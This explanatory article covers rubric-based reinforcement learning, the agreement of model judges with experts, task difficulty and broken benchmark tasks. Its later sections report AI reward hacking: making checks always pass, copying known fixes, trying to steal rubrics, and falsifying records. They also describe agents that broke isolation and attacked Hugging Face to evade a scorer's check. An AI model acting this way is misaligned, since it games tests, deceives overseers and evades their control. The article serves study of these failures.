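Training needs a single number, so the developer has to combine the verdicts. Mehta and colleagues sort criteria into required ones (R), bonus ones (B) and penalty ones (P). Let s(c) be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion c, and 0 if not. The reward is

r = (1/|R|) Σ_R s(c) + α · (1/|B|) Σ_B s(c) − β · (1/|P|) Σ_P [1 − s(c)]

The first term is the share of required criteria that the response meets. The second adds reward for meeting bonus criteria and subtracts nothing for missing them. The third subtracts reward when the response commits a fault described by a penalty criterion, but adds nothing when it avoids the fault. The developer chooses α and β, which set how much bonuses and penalties count. A group with no criteria contributes zero.

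Suppose Marta's rubric has five required criteria: the memo recommends buying, puts the cost of buying at €16,400, puts the cost of the lease at €18,240, fits on one page, and avoids terms the baker would have to look up. The two bonus criteria are for noticing that the lease would be cheaper if the oven resold for less than €2,160, and that it would be cheaper at a rent below about €342 a month. The two penalty criteria are that the memo invents no facts and doesn't lecture the baker about closing her shop. Let α be 0.2 and β be 0.4.

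A model writes a memo that gets the advice and both costs right, in plain language, but runs onto a second page. It mentions the resale price at which the lease would win. It also claims, with no basis, that the new oven will cut her energy bill by 12%. The memo meets four of five required criteria, one of two bonuses, and commits one of two faults:

r = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

A second memo leaves out the resale value, puts the cost of buying at €20,400 and recommends the lease. It is one page long, easy to read and free of invented facts, so it meets three of five required criteria and scores 0.6. That is only 0.1 less than the memo with the right advice, even though following the second memo would cost the baker €1,840.

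The formula allows this because every required criterion counts the same. One remedy is to weight the criteria. In *LexRubric*, legal experts give each one between −10 and 10 points, and clinicians working with Shah and colleagues also set weights. Another is a gate like the one for web applications, which would give a reward of 0 to any memo that recommends the wrong option. For its ComplexConstraints training, Surge used neither and set α and β to zero, so the reward was the share of criteria met. With 10 to 40 criteria per task, one wrong verdict changes the reward only a little. During training, a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria also gets a higher reward than one that meets 15, although both fail the task as a whole.

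### How far model judges agree with experts

A score is only as accurate as the verdicts used to calculate it. On the legal tasks, the model judge agreed with experts on 79% of criteria. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a model graded students' answers to university chemistry questions and matched the human grader on 78% of criteria, or 81% after seeing five graded examples. An older and much smaller model, trained specifically on that kind of grading, had reached 87%.

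One wrong verdict in five is a bigger problem when the errors are systematic, as they often are. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the same judge spotted 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. Training a model against such a judge does little to discourage overlong replies.

Judges can also misapply a good rubric. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the instruction called for a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both answers failed this requirement, then chose a winner by counting the other items.

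A common remedy is to use a panel of judges, on the theory that different models make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests that theory on about 5,000 verdicts from nine sets of human-graded work. It compares three language models with two much cheaper classifiers, which return probabilities without explanations. When one of the classifiers, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. On criteria with a rating scale, the judges in every set agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

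The judges appear to do poorly against human ratings, which are themselves an imperfect standard. In four of the six sets with several human raters, the judges matched the average human rating at least as closely as a single rater matched the average of the others. The judges failed most clearly on essays by language learners, where human raters agreed with one another far more than the judges agreed with them.

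In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to use disagreement among judges to repair rubrics. Five model judges from three companies graded the same work, and one of them then rewrote the criteria they had disagreed on most often. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the margin Han and Kim had set in advance. A developer who checks only whether the judges agree could easily mistake the result on news summaries for progress. Surge's flip test is safer because an expert supplies the correct verdict.

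Judging is cheap. Han and Kim paid $237 for 129,770 verdicts, less than a fifth of a cent each. At that price, grading 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks on 20 criteria would cost under $600. Judging long reports and spreadsheets would cost more, but still little compared with the $200,000 or more a laboratory would pay for the tasks.

### Rubrics that models write

The expert's time is the expensive part, so laboratories would like models to write the rubrics too. Zhang and colleagues measured how much less accurate model judges are with such rubrics than with an expert's. They asked the judges to pick the better response in each of 1,147 pairs for which people had already chosen. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 52% of the time with no rubric, 55% with a rubric it wrote itself and 83% with an expert's. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the expert's rubric than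 with the judge's own. Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap.

The models' rubrics tended to miss what the instruction left unsaid. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The expert's rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so a response that made up a rate of 3% scored higher than the one that asked.

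Surge, which sells expert work, cites this gap as evidence in favour of experts. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose unusually hard pairs designed to mislead, such as those where the worse answer is longer or better formatted. But other evidence also favours experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports a case in which naively generated rubrics made a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *RUBAS* (2026) finds that rubrics revised by people are generally stricter. According to *SoK* (2026), generated rubrics in law have so far fallen short of expert ones, and nobody yet knows whether expert review can fix them at an acceptable cost.

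The clinical notes are the main exception. A clinician's rubric cost $29.50 and a model's $0.02. For early versions of the software, the rankings of notes produced with two clinicians' rubrics were more alike than those produced with a clinician's and a model's. By the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues think this is partly because the notes had become so good that there was little left to rank. The task may also suit a model because nearly everything a good note should contain is in the transcript or the patient's chart, so there is less to infer than in the question about savings.

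Several teams are trying to improve generated rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that showing a model expert rubrics for similar questions makes its own rubrics look more like an expert's but doesn't reliably improve their meaning. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model act as an attacker, writing a bad response that satisfies every criterion, and then switch roles to repair the rubric, for up to seven rounds. For example, if the rubric checks only that the response names Paris as the capital of France, the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia. On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics written in one go.

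Models can also write the whole task. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model find descriptions of office work on the web, search for real public files to go with them, and write an instruction and a rubric of about 15 items. Claude Opus 4.5 then did the work, and a checker compared the result with the rubric. When the two didn't match, the pipeline revised whichever was wrong. This produced 4,000 tasks with real, messy files. But models supplied both the rubric and the reference answer, so both can rest on the same unstated assumption, like the one in Marta's task that was found only when the second accountant worked through it.

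One compromise is to have experts do a small amount of work once and then reuse it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) propose this for an assistant that searches financial documents. Experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain each grade. The explanations become four weighted criteria, and the developer checks the judge's scores against the experts' grades before training starts. In their experiment, the same four criteria worked for about 79,000 training questions because every question called for the same thing, a better search query. A memo about an oven and a request for help with Spanish have almost no criteria in common, so each still needs its own rubric.

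## Setting the difficulty and checking the tasks a model fails

Reinforcement learning compares a model's better attempts at a task with its worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, even if the instructions are clear and the rubric has been carefully tested. Laboratories look for tasks that the model passes only some of the time. When a model never passes a task, they also have to find out whether the task is too hard or broken. As models improve, it becomes more likely that the task is broken.

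### Learning from the difference between attempts

Laboratories commonly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1, or a variant of it. The model attempts the same task G times, and these attempts form a group. If attempt i receives reward r_i, its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

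Suppose a model attempts the Lisbon task eight times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed attempt has one of about −0.38. With four successes, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a success has a stronger effect when it is rare. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

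It is easy to work out how often this happens. If the model passes with probability p on each attempt, all G attempts pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, from which the model can learn, is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group with 8 attempts | Chance with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% |
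| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

At a pass rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight attempts are wasted because they contain no success. A group of 64 has a 73% chance of including one, but it takes eight times as many attempts, and eight separate groups of eight would have the same chance between them. Larger groups help with hard tasks mainly because they give the model more chances to succeed once.

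Rubrics are an easier way to get mixed groups, because partial credit distinguishes between attempts that all fail the task. This matters most on hard tasks. Mehta and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the strongest model on Surge's ComplexConstraints test met every criterion in only 40.4% of tasks, and that two of the 18 models never did.

With partial credit, a small grading error can have a large effect when the attempts are nearly equal, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose eight memos are equally good and should all score 0.80, but the judge wrongly marks one of 20 criteria as met in one memo and gives it 0.85. That memo's advantage is 2.65, the same as for the single success on the Lisbon task.

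### Choosing a difficulty band

Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. These rules differ, since one success in 128 is a pass rate of only 0.8%. Luck also affects which tasks are kept. A model that passes a task 2% of the time will fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time, so the laboratory would sometimes throw away a task it wanted. A task with a pass rate of 0.5% has a 47% chance of being kept because the model succeeds at least once in 128 attempts.

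One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%, probably because the model already does the task most of the time and the laboratory could use the same computing power on a task it can learn more from. A shortage of mixed groups doesn't explain the limit, since at 70% nearly all groups of eight attempts still contain both passes and failures.

The same person recommended a mixture of tasks, some with a pass rate of 0%, some 5% and some 30%. After some training, the model starts to pass tasks it used to fail every time. This depends on the tasks sharing skills, which another interviewee also asked for. In CoreCraft, for instance, an agent counting orders for a simple request might learn that a search returns at most ten results. It could then handle a harder request that it had always failed because it didn't know about the limit. A pass rate therefore describes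 one model at one point in its training, and the developer has to keep measuring it.

The AI laboratory Reflection describes its filters in unusual detail in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It gathered several million tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. It rejected tasks on which a group's rewards were all or mostly zero, or all or mostly full. Rejecting tasks with mostly zero rewards is stricter than requiring one success in 64, and Reflection could do so because it had so many tasks to choose from. Training then produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. When the run was 83% complete, Reflection added a harder set of software tasks.

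Reflection also checked whether tasks were easy or hard for the wrong reasons. A question that gives away its own answer looks easy. A task looks hard if the agent can't reach a website it needs, or if the time limit is too short for a correct program to finish. A task can also look hard because the grader rejects correct answers. Reflection's first program for checking mathematics answers marked "sqrt(13)" wrong because it recognised the square root of 13 only when the model wrote it in a typesetting language.

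A pass rate inside the band doesn't prove that a task is sound. The faulty answer key for the Lisbon task lists the Alfama flat, which is cheapest per night but not once the cleaning fee is included. Suppose a model correctly adds the fee in seven attempts and forgets it in the eighth. The grader passes only the eighth attempt, which gets an advantage of 2.65, while the seven correct attempts get −0.38 each. Training then teaches the model to ignore cleaning fees. From the scores alone, the task looks excellent, hard but possible. If the model had remembered the fee all eight times, the grader would have failed every attempt, and the only harm would have been wasted computing.

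### Why broken tasks collect among the failures

In a test, by contrast, broken tasks do their damage even if the model never passes them, because each one counts against its score. Suppose a share b of the tasks have wrong answer keys and the model fails all of these. It also fails a share f of the sound tasks. Broken tasks then make up this share of its failures:

b / (b + (1 − b) · f)

Suppose 5% of tasks have wrong answer keys and models always fail those tasks. A model that also fails half the sound tasks fails 52.5 of every 100 tasks, and the 5 broken ones make up about 10% of its failures. A better model that fails only 5% of the sound tasks fails 9.75 of every 100, and the broken ones make up about 51% of its failures. If it failed only 1% of the sound tasks, the share would be 84%.

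The same arithmetic applies to an expert trying to stump a model. If the expert makes a mistake in one question out of 20, nearly all of the questions that stump a weak model will be sound. With a strong model, half of the questions that seem to stump it may be the result of the expert's errors. A supplier that pays for every question the model gets wrong will then pay for many bad questions, unless someone checks them.

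A test that keeps only the questions models fail has this problem from the start. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts submitted over 70,000 questions, and the 13,000 that the models of the time failed went on to human reviewers. If only 5% of the submissions had wrong answer keys and the models failed all of those, they would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The reviewers would have had to catch nearly all of them to reduce the share to 5%.

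### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks based on real problem reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix. It succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests, including those that programmers wrote for the original fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three people checking each task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were still faulty.

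In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked any fault they found. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults.

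In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that weren't in the problem report. One task was to make a program that draws diagrams of code show the types of variables. The hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation" from the original fix, so a model that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail before the tests checked any of its work. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond what the report described. One report described a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs, so models fixed the one described and failed. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

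The 82 tasks are 16% of the full test, well above Epoch AI's estimate, even though OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. If it scored 80.9%, it would have failed only about 14 sound tasks.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 broken tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem report didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about the tasks, varying its approach over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The test therefore partly measured memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

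It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on the newer test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks. An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and recorded attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times in the original software, running tests and reading nearby code to see whether it cleared up any ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the test. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the test. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

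Some of these faults had also appeared in the earlier benchmark, but OpenAI found two other kinds: misleading instructions, and tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Its first audit was unlikely to find many tests that check too little, because it looked only at tasks that o3 often failed.

Models were also passing broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. A pass rate of 80.3% leaves 144 failures. Even if all of them were on broken tasks, the best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the researcher judged broken, or 105 of the engineers' 249. Tests that check too little can't account for all of these passes, since the engineers named that as the most common problem in only about 69 tasks. In the others, the model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is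 broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Broken tasks could therefore make a model look better as well as worse, so adding 30 points to its score wouldn't correct it.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to examine the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended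 on interpretation, as Ríos (2025) summarises in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*.

A published paper can be wrong too, so an answer that contradicts one isn't necessarily wrong. Scale AI did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. That is lower, but still high enough to matter for models that get most of the sound questions right.

The exam's physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, identified 99 questions in the exam that had an exact answer and required several steps of physical reasoning. On close review, the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers then started detailed work on 90 of the questions and had to drop 11, some because the question was contradictory or described an imaginary universe too vaguely to have a single answer.

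The most thorough review covers all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba proceeded:

1. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the author's explanation separately.
2. Several leading models attempted the question up to eight times, and a program compared their answers with the official one.
3. The team's own experts weighed this evidence and accepted a question only if they found no fault in either the question or the answer.
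4. For questions that seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and the team's experts chose or combined them. They could correct a question but not change what it was meant to test.

The team accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. More of the official answers may be right than the 27% of questions accepted unchanged, because 10 of the 19 kinds of fault the team recorded concern the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others are errors of notation. Some of the uncertain questions may also be sound but need a specialist the team didn't have.

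Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points, as one would expect if they had been losing points for correct answers. However, models also helped find the faults and suggest repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards their own. Alibaba's experts made the final decisions, but a group that had never seen the models' answers would be a stronger check.

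On 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, one of the exam's makers, released an updated HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that it has been correcting for a year with outside experts. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement for the original once models reach its "noise ceiling", the score above which mistakes in the exam prevent further progress. The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. This keeps the exam useful for longer, but it again risks adding questions that are hard because their answers are wrong, so the new questions need at least as much checking as the old ones.

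HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. It now counts for 10% of the overall index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Checking a task that no model has passed

In the blind solve that one founder recommended to Barber and Denain, a second person works on the task without seeing the answer. A matching answer is good evidence that the key is correct when the answer is a number like €16,400, because two people who make different mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. It is weaker evidence for a four-option multiple-choice question, where a guess will match the key a quarter of the time. If both experts make the same unstated assumption, they will agree and neither will notice the ambiguity. The second expert must have only the information the model gets, and if they have to ask the author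 what "cheapest" means, the task has a fault.

A blind solve takes nearly as much expert time as the original solution, but a developer can save money by starting with the tasks the model fails. In the earlier example with the stronger model, a second expert would solve fewer than 10 tasks in every 100, and about half of those would be broken. But a developer who checks only failures will miss wrong keys that the model happens to match, and nearly every correction will raise the model's score. To estimate the true error rate, someone also has to check a random sample of the tasks the model passed.

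*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) used a check of this kind for a test of whether models can recognise the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. A program generated 2,200 multiple-choice questions, and four models tried them. On 1,013 of the questions, at most two models were right, and on 147 of those, none were. Two researchers then reviewed each of the 1,013. They knew roughly how hard the question had been for the models but not which answers the models had chosen, and they could try it themselves before deciding whether it was valid. They kept a question only if both agreed that it had one correct answer and that a person could find it.

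After this review and some balancing between question types, 354 questions remained. The strongest model tested later, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 83.9% of them correctly, which would be very unlikely if many of the answer keys were wrong. A later model's success is useful evidence that a task was sound, provided the model hasn't memorised the answer or found a way to pass without doing the task.

Programs can do part of the checking for tasks with an environment. For command-line tasks, Reflection required a script containing the reference solution to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that does nothing to earn zero in all five. These checks, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, catch broken software and graders that give inconsistent results. They would not have caught the "get_annotation" fault in SWE-bench Verified, because the original programmers' fix passes the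 tests that came with it.

To find faults like that in its software tasks, Reflection had an AI agent look for other reasonable ways to satisfy the instructions and, where practical, write one and run it. If the tests rejected the alternative, the task was probably unfair. In a separate check, a model reviewed the instructions and tests without the reference solution, because seeing it might have made a vague instruction look clearer than it was. The model reviewed each task three times for each of three criteria, and a single valid objection was enough to reject the task. During training, other models examined groups of attempts that had all failed and tried to determine whether the task, the environment or the grader was at fault.

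The models' own answers can help experts decide which tasks to check first. Zhai and colleagues found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the official answer. If several models confidently give the same answer and it differs from the official one, an expert should check the official answer. But the models' agreement isn't enough reason to change it, because different models often make the same mistakes, as the comparisons of model judges showed.

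Reflection took a simpler approach with some of its command-line tasks, discarding any that a strong model failed to solve in a set number of attempts. It acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible. A laboratory that can generate millions of tasks can reasonably accept losing some good ones to get rid of the bad. The same rule would make no sense for someone who wants to know where the best models still fail, because it would remove every task that could show it. Checking those tasks requires an expert who can solve them, and one may be hard to find. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions, each labeled with the kind of specialist it still needs.

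## Catching models that game the score

A task can have a correct answer key and suitable difficulty and still reward the wrong behaviour. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and said a grader rarely achieves it on the first try.

### How a shortcut earns a reward

Suppose a model has to correct an error in a company's accounts that makes two totals differ by €340. The grader checks that the cell showing the difference reads 0, so the model gets full reward whether it finds and corrects the mistyped invoice or just types 0 into the cell. If the expert who wrote the task left the corrected workbook in another folder, the model can copy it. If another model grades a written explanation of the error, a long, confident explanation can win marks even when it is wrong.

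All three happen in practice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models that decided during training to make a checking function always return "true". The survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, but most of its evidence is from AI companies and independent testers. In programming tasks, the forgotten answer is often in the project's version history, which includes versions from after the fix if the project is copied carelessly. Judges can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins. The models trained with it began to mention goblins, OpenAI used some of their text to train newer models, and several ended up with the same habit.

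A model can find such gaps by chance. Suppose it can't find the mistyped invoice, and in one of eight attempts it types 0 and passes. Training then reinforces typing 0, as it would any rare success. If the task is impossible, every success comes from a shortcut, so the model can learn only shortcuts from it. A filter based on pass rates won't remove the task, because a task the model games in 5% of attempts looks like a hard but solvable one.

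### Rising rewards without better work

The reward rises whether the model improves or cheats, so a developer needs a second measure to tell which is happening. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is the real quality of the work, B is what the judge's biases add, and ε is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B while the average of r_true stays level or falls. Normally nobody can see B and r_true separately, so Wang and colleagues planted a bias themselves. They used one judge's score as the measure of quality and added a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a certain layout, a blessing for the reader, and praise for the response itself. They then trained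 a small model on instruction following and on health questions, with one feature per run.

In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its reward kept climbing while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. It began sooner when the feature that earned the bonus was already common in good responses, probably because training reinforced the two together. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

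Real judges have biases that nobody planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models from different companies checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

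Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The model judge in *LexRubric* agreed with the legal experts at a similar rate, 79%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a judge can have a respectable agreement rate and still be poor to train against.

The wrong verdicts fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, credited a point that the response never made, or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. In Marta's task about the baker's oven, for example, if a criterion asks for the cost of buying and the cost of leasing, the judge might pass a memo that gives only one.

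A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics left things out. Even when the strong judge had supplied the reward, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that reward including something, which longer responses can meet more easily. The judges without a rubric were also models, but model judges often overlook excessive length, so their preference for the shorter responses is fairly convincing.

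### How often models game coding tasks

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. According to Rogero, the model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index that month. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Any new test can reorder a ranking, but Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests, possibly because it copied less.

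Asking a model not to cheat has had little effect. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gave models the same task with different versions of the prompt. Models gamed the task in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat". The rate was 70% when METR asked them not to "reward hack", and 95% when it asked them to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The differences may be due to chance, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of a test called MirrorCode in about 80% of its attempts, sometimes by trying to steal the grading rubric.

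These conspicuous cases don't show how models behave on average. Rogero also cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

Two recent tests of the newest models found very different rates of cheating. The security start-up Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and above 10% for models from several other companies. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench places a file containing the answer in every task. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports rates of 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra, the lowest in the test, and 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Fable 5.1 used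 the file in 5% of games but in every task that involved a report or a knowledge question.

The instructions probably explain part of the difference, since CheatBench didn't forbid using the file. An employee who finds a finished analysis in a shared folder might reasonably use it. But that doesn't excuse a Claude Opus model that, after seven failed attempts to design a protein, found another agent's results, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

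It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, with exceptions for one company's models in each, and a third in which they cheated less.

### Whether the habit spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that gaming a task, for example by typing 0 into a spreadsheet, can lead to worse behaviour. It studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its own products, and found that a model that learned to game its tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although none of the tasks had rewarded this. According to Rogero, further training on human preferences removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Testing a model only by chatting with it could therefore miss the problem.

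It worked better to tell the model in its training instructions that gaming the score was allowed. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting. A model that takes the shortcut is then doing something its instructions permit, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the shortcut. Why this works is still poorly understood.

A later Anthropic study found a narrower effect. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it cheated on graded tasks at every opportunity. But on tests without grading or hacking, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. It dropped these refusals when the researchers said the task would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

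This qualifies the 2025 result, since the bad behaviour stayed within one kind of situation. It is only partly reassuring, because an agent can still do a lot of harm while working on a graded task.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Some tasks were broken because the weakness couldn't be used that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging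 Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, though early news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents already had a way to produce the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, and they spent most of their effort on getting past that check. Some also falsified parts of their own records, though the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials.

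OpenAI had never switched the check on. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) writes that OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. A broken task usually lowers a model's test score by a few points, but here broken tasks gave agents with a great deal of time and computing power a reason to attack the scoring system.

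The habit may have come from training. OpenAI acknowledged that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training. According to Rogero, models in training had exploited an internal OpenAI system for more than two months. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It closed the gap and continued the training, but days later the agents found another way in. If attempts that used the system scored higher, training would have reinforced them. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because the terms of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose. They also spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the records, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

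### What the defences miss

The first step is to close the leaks, for example by deleting a project's later history and cutting off the internet. This reduces cheating, but only through leaks that someone has found. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried other commands.

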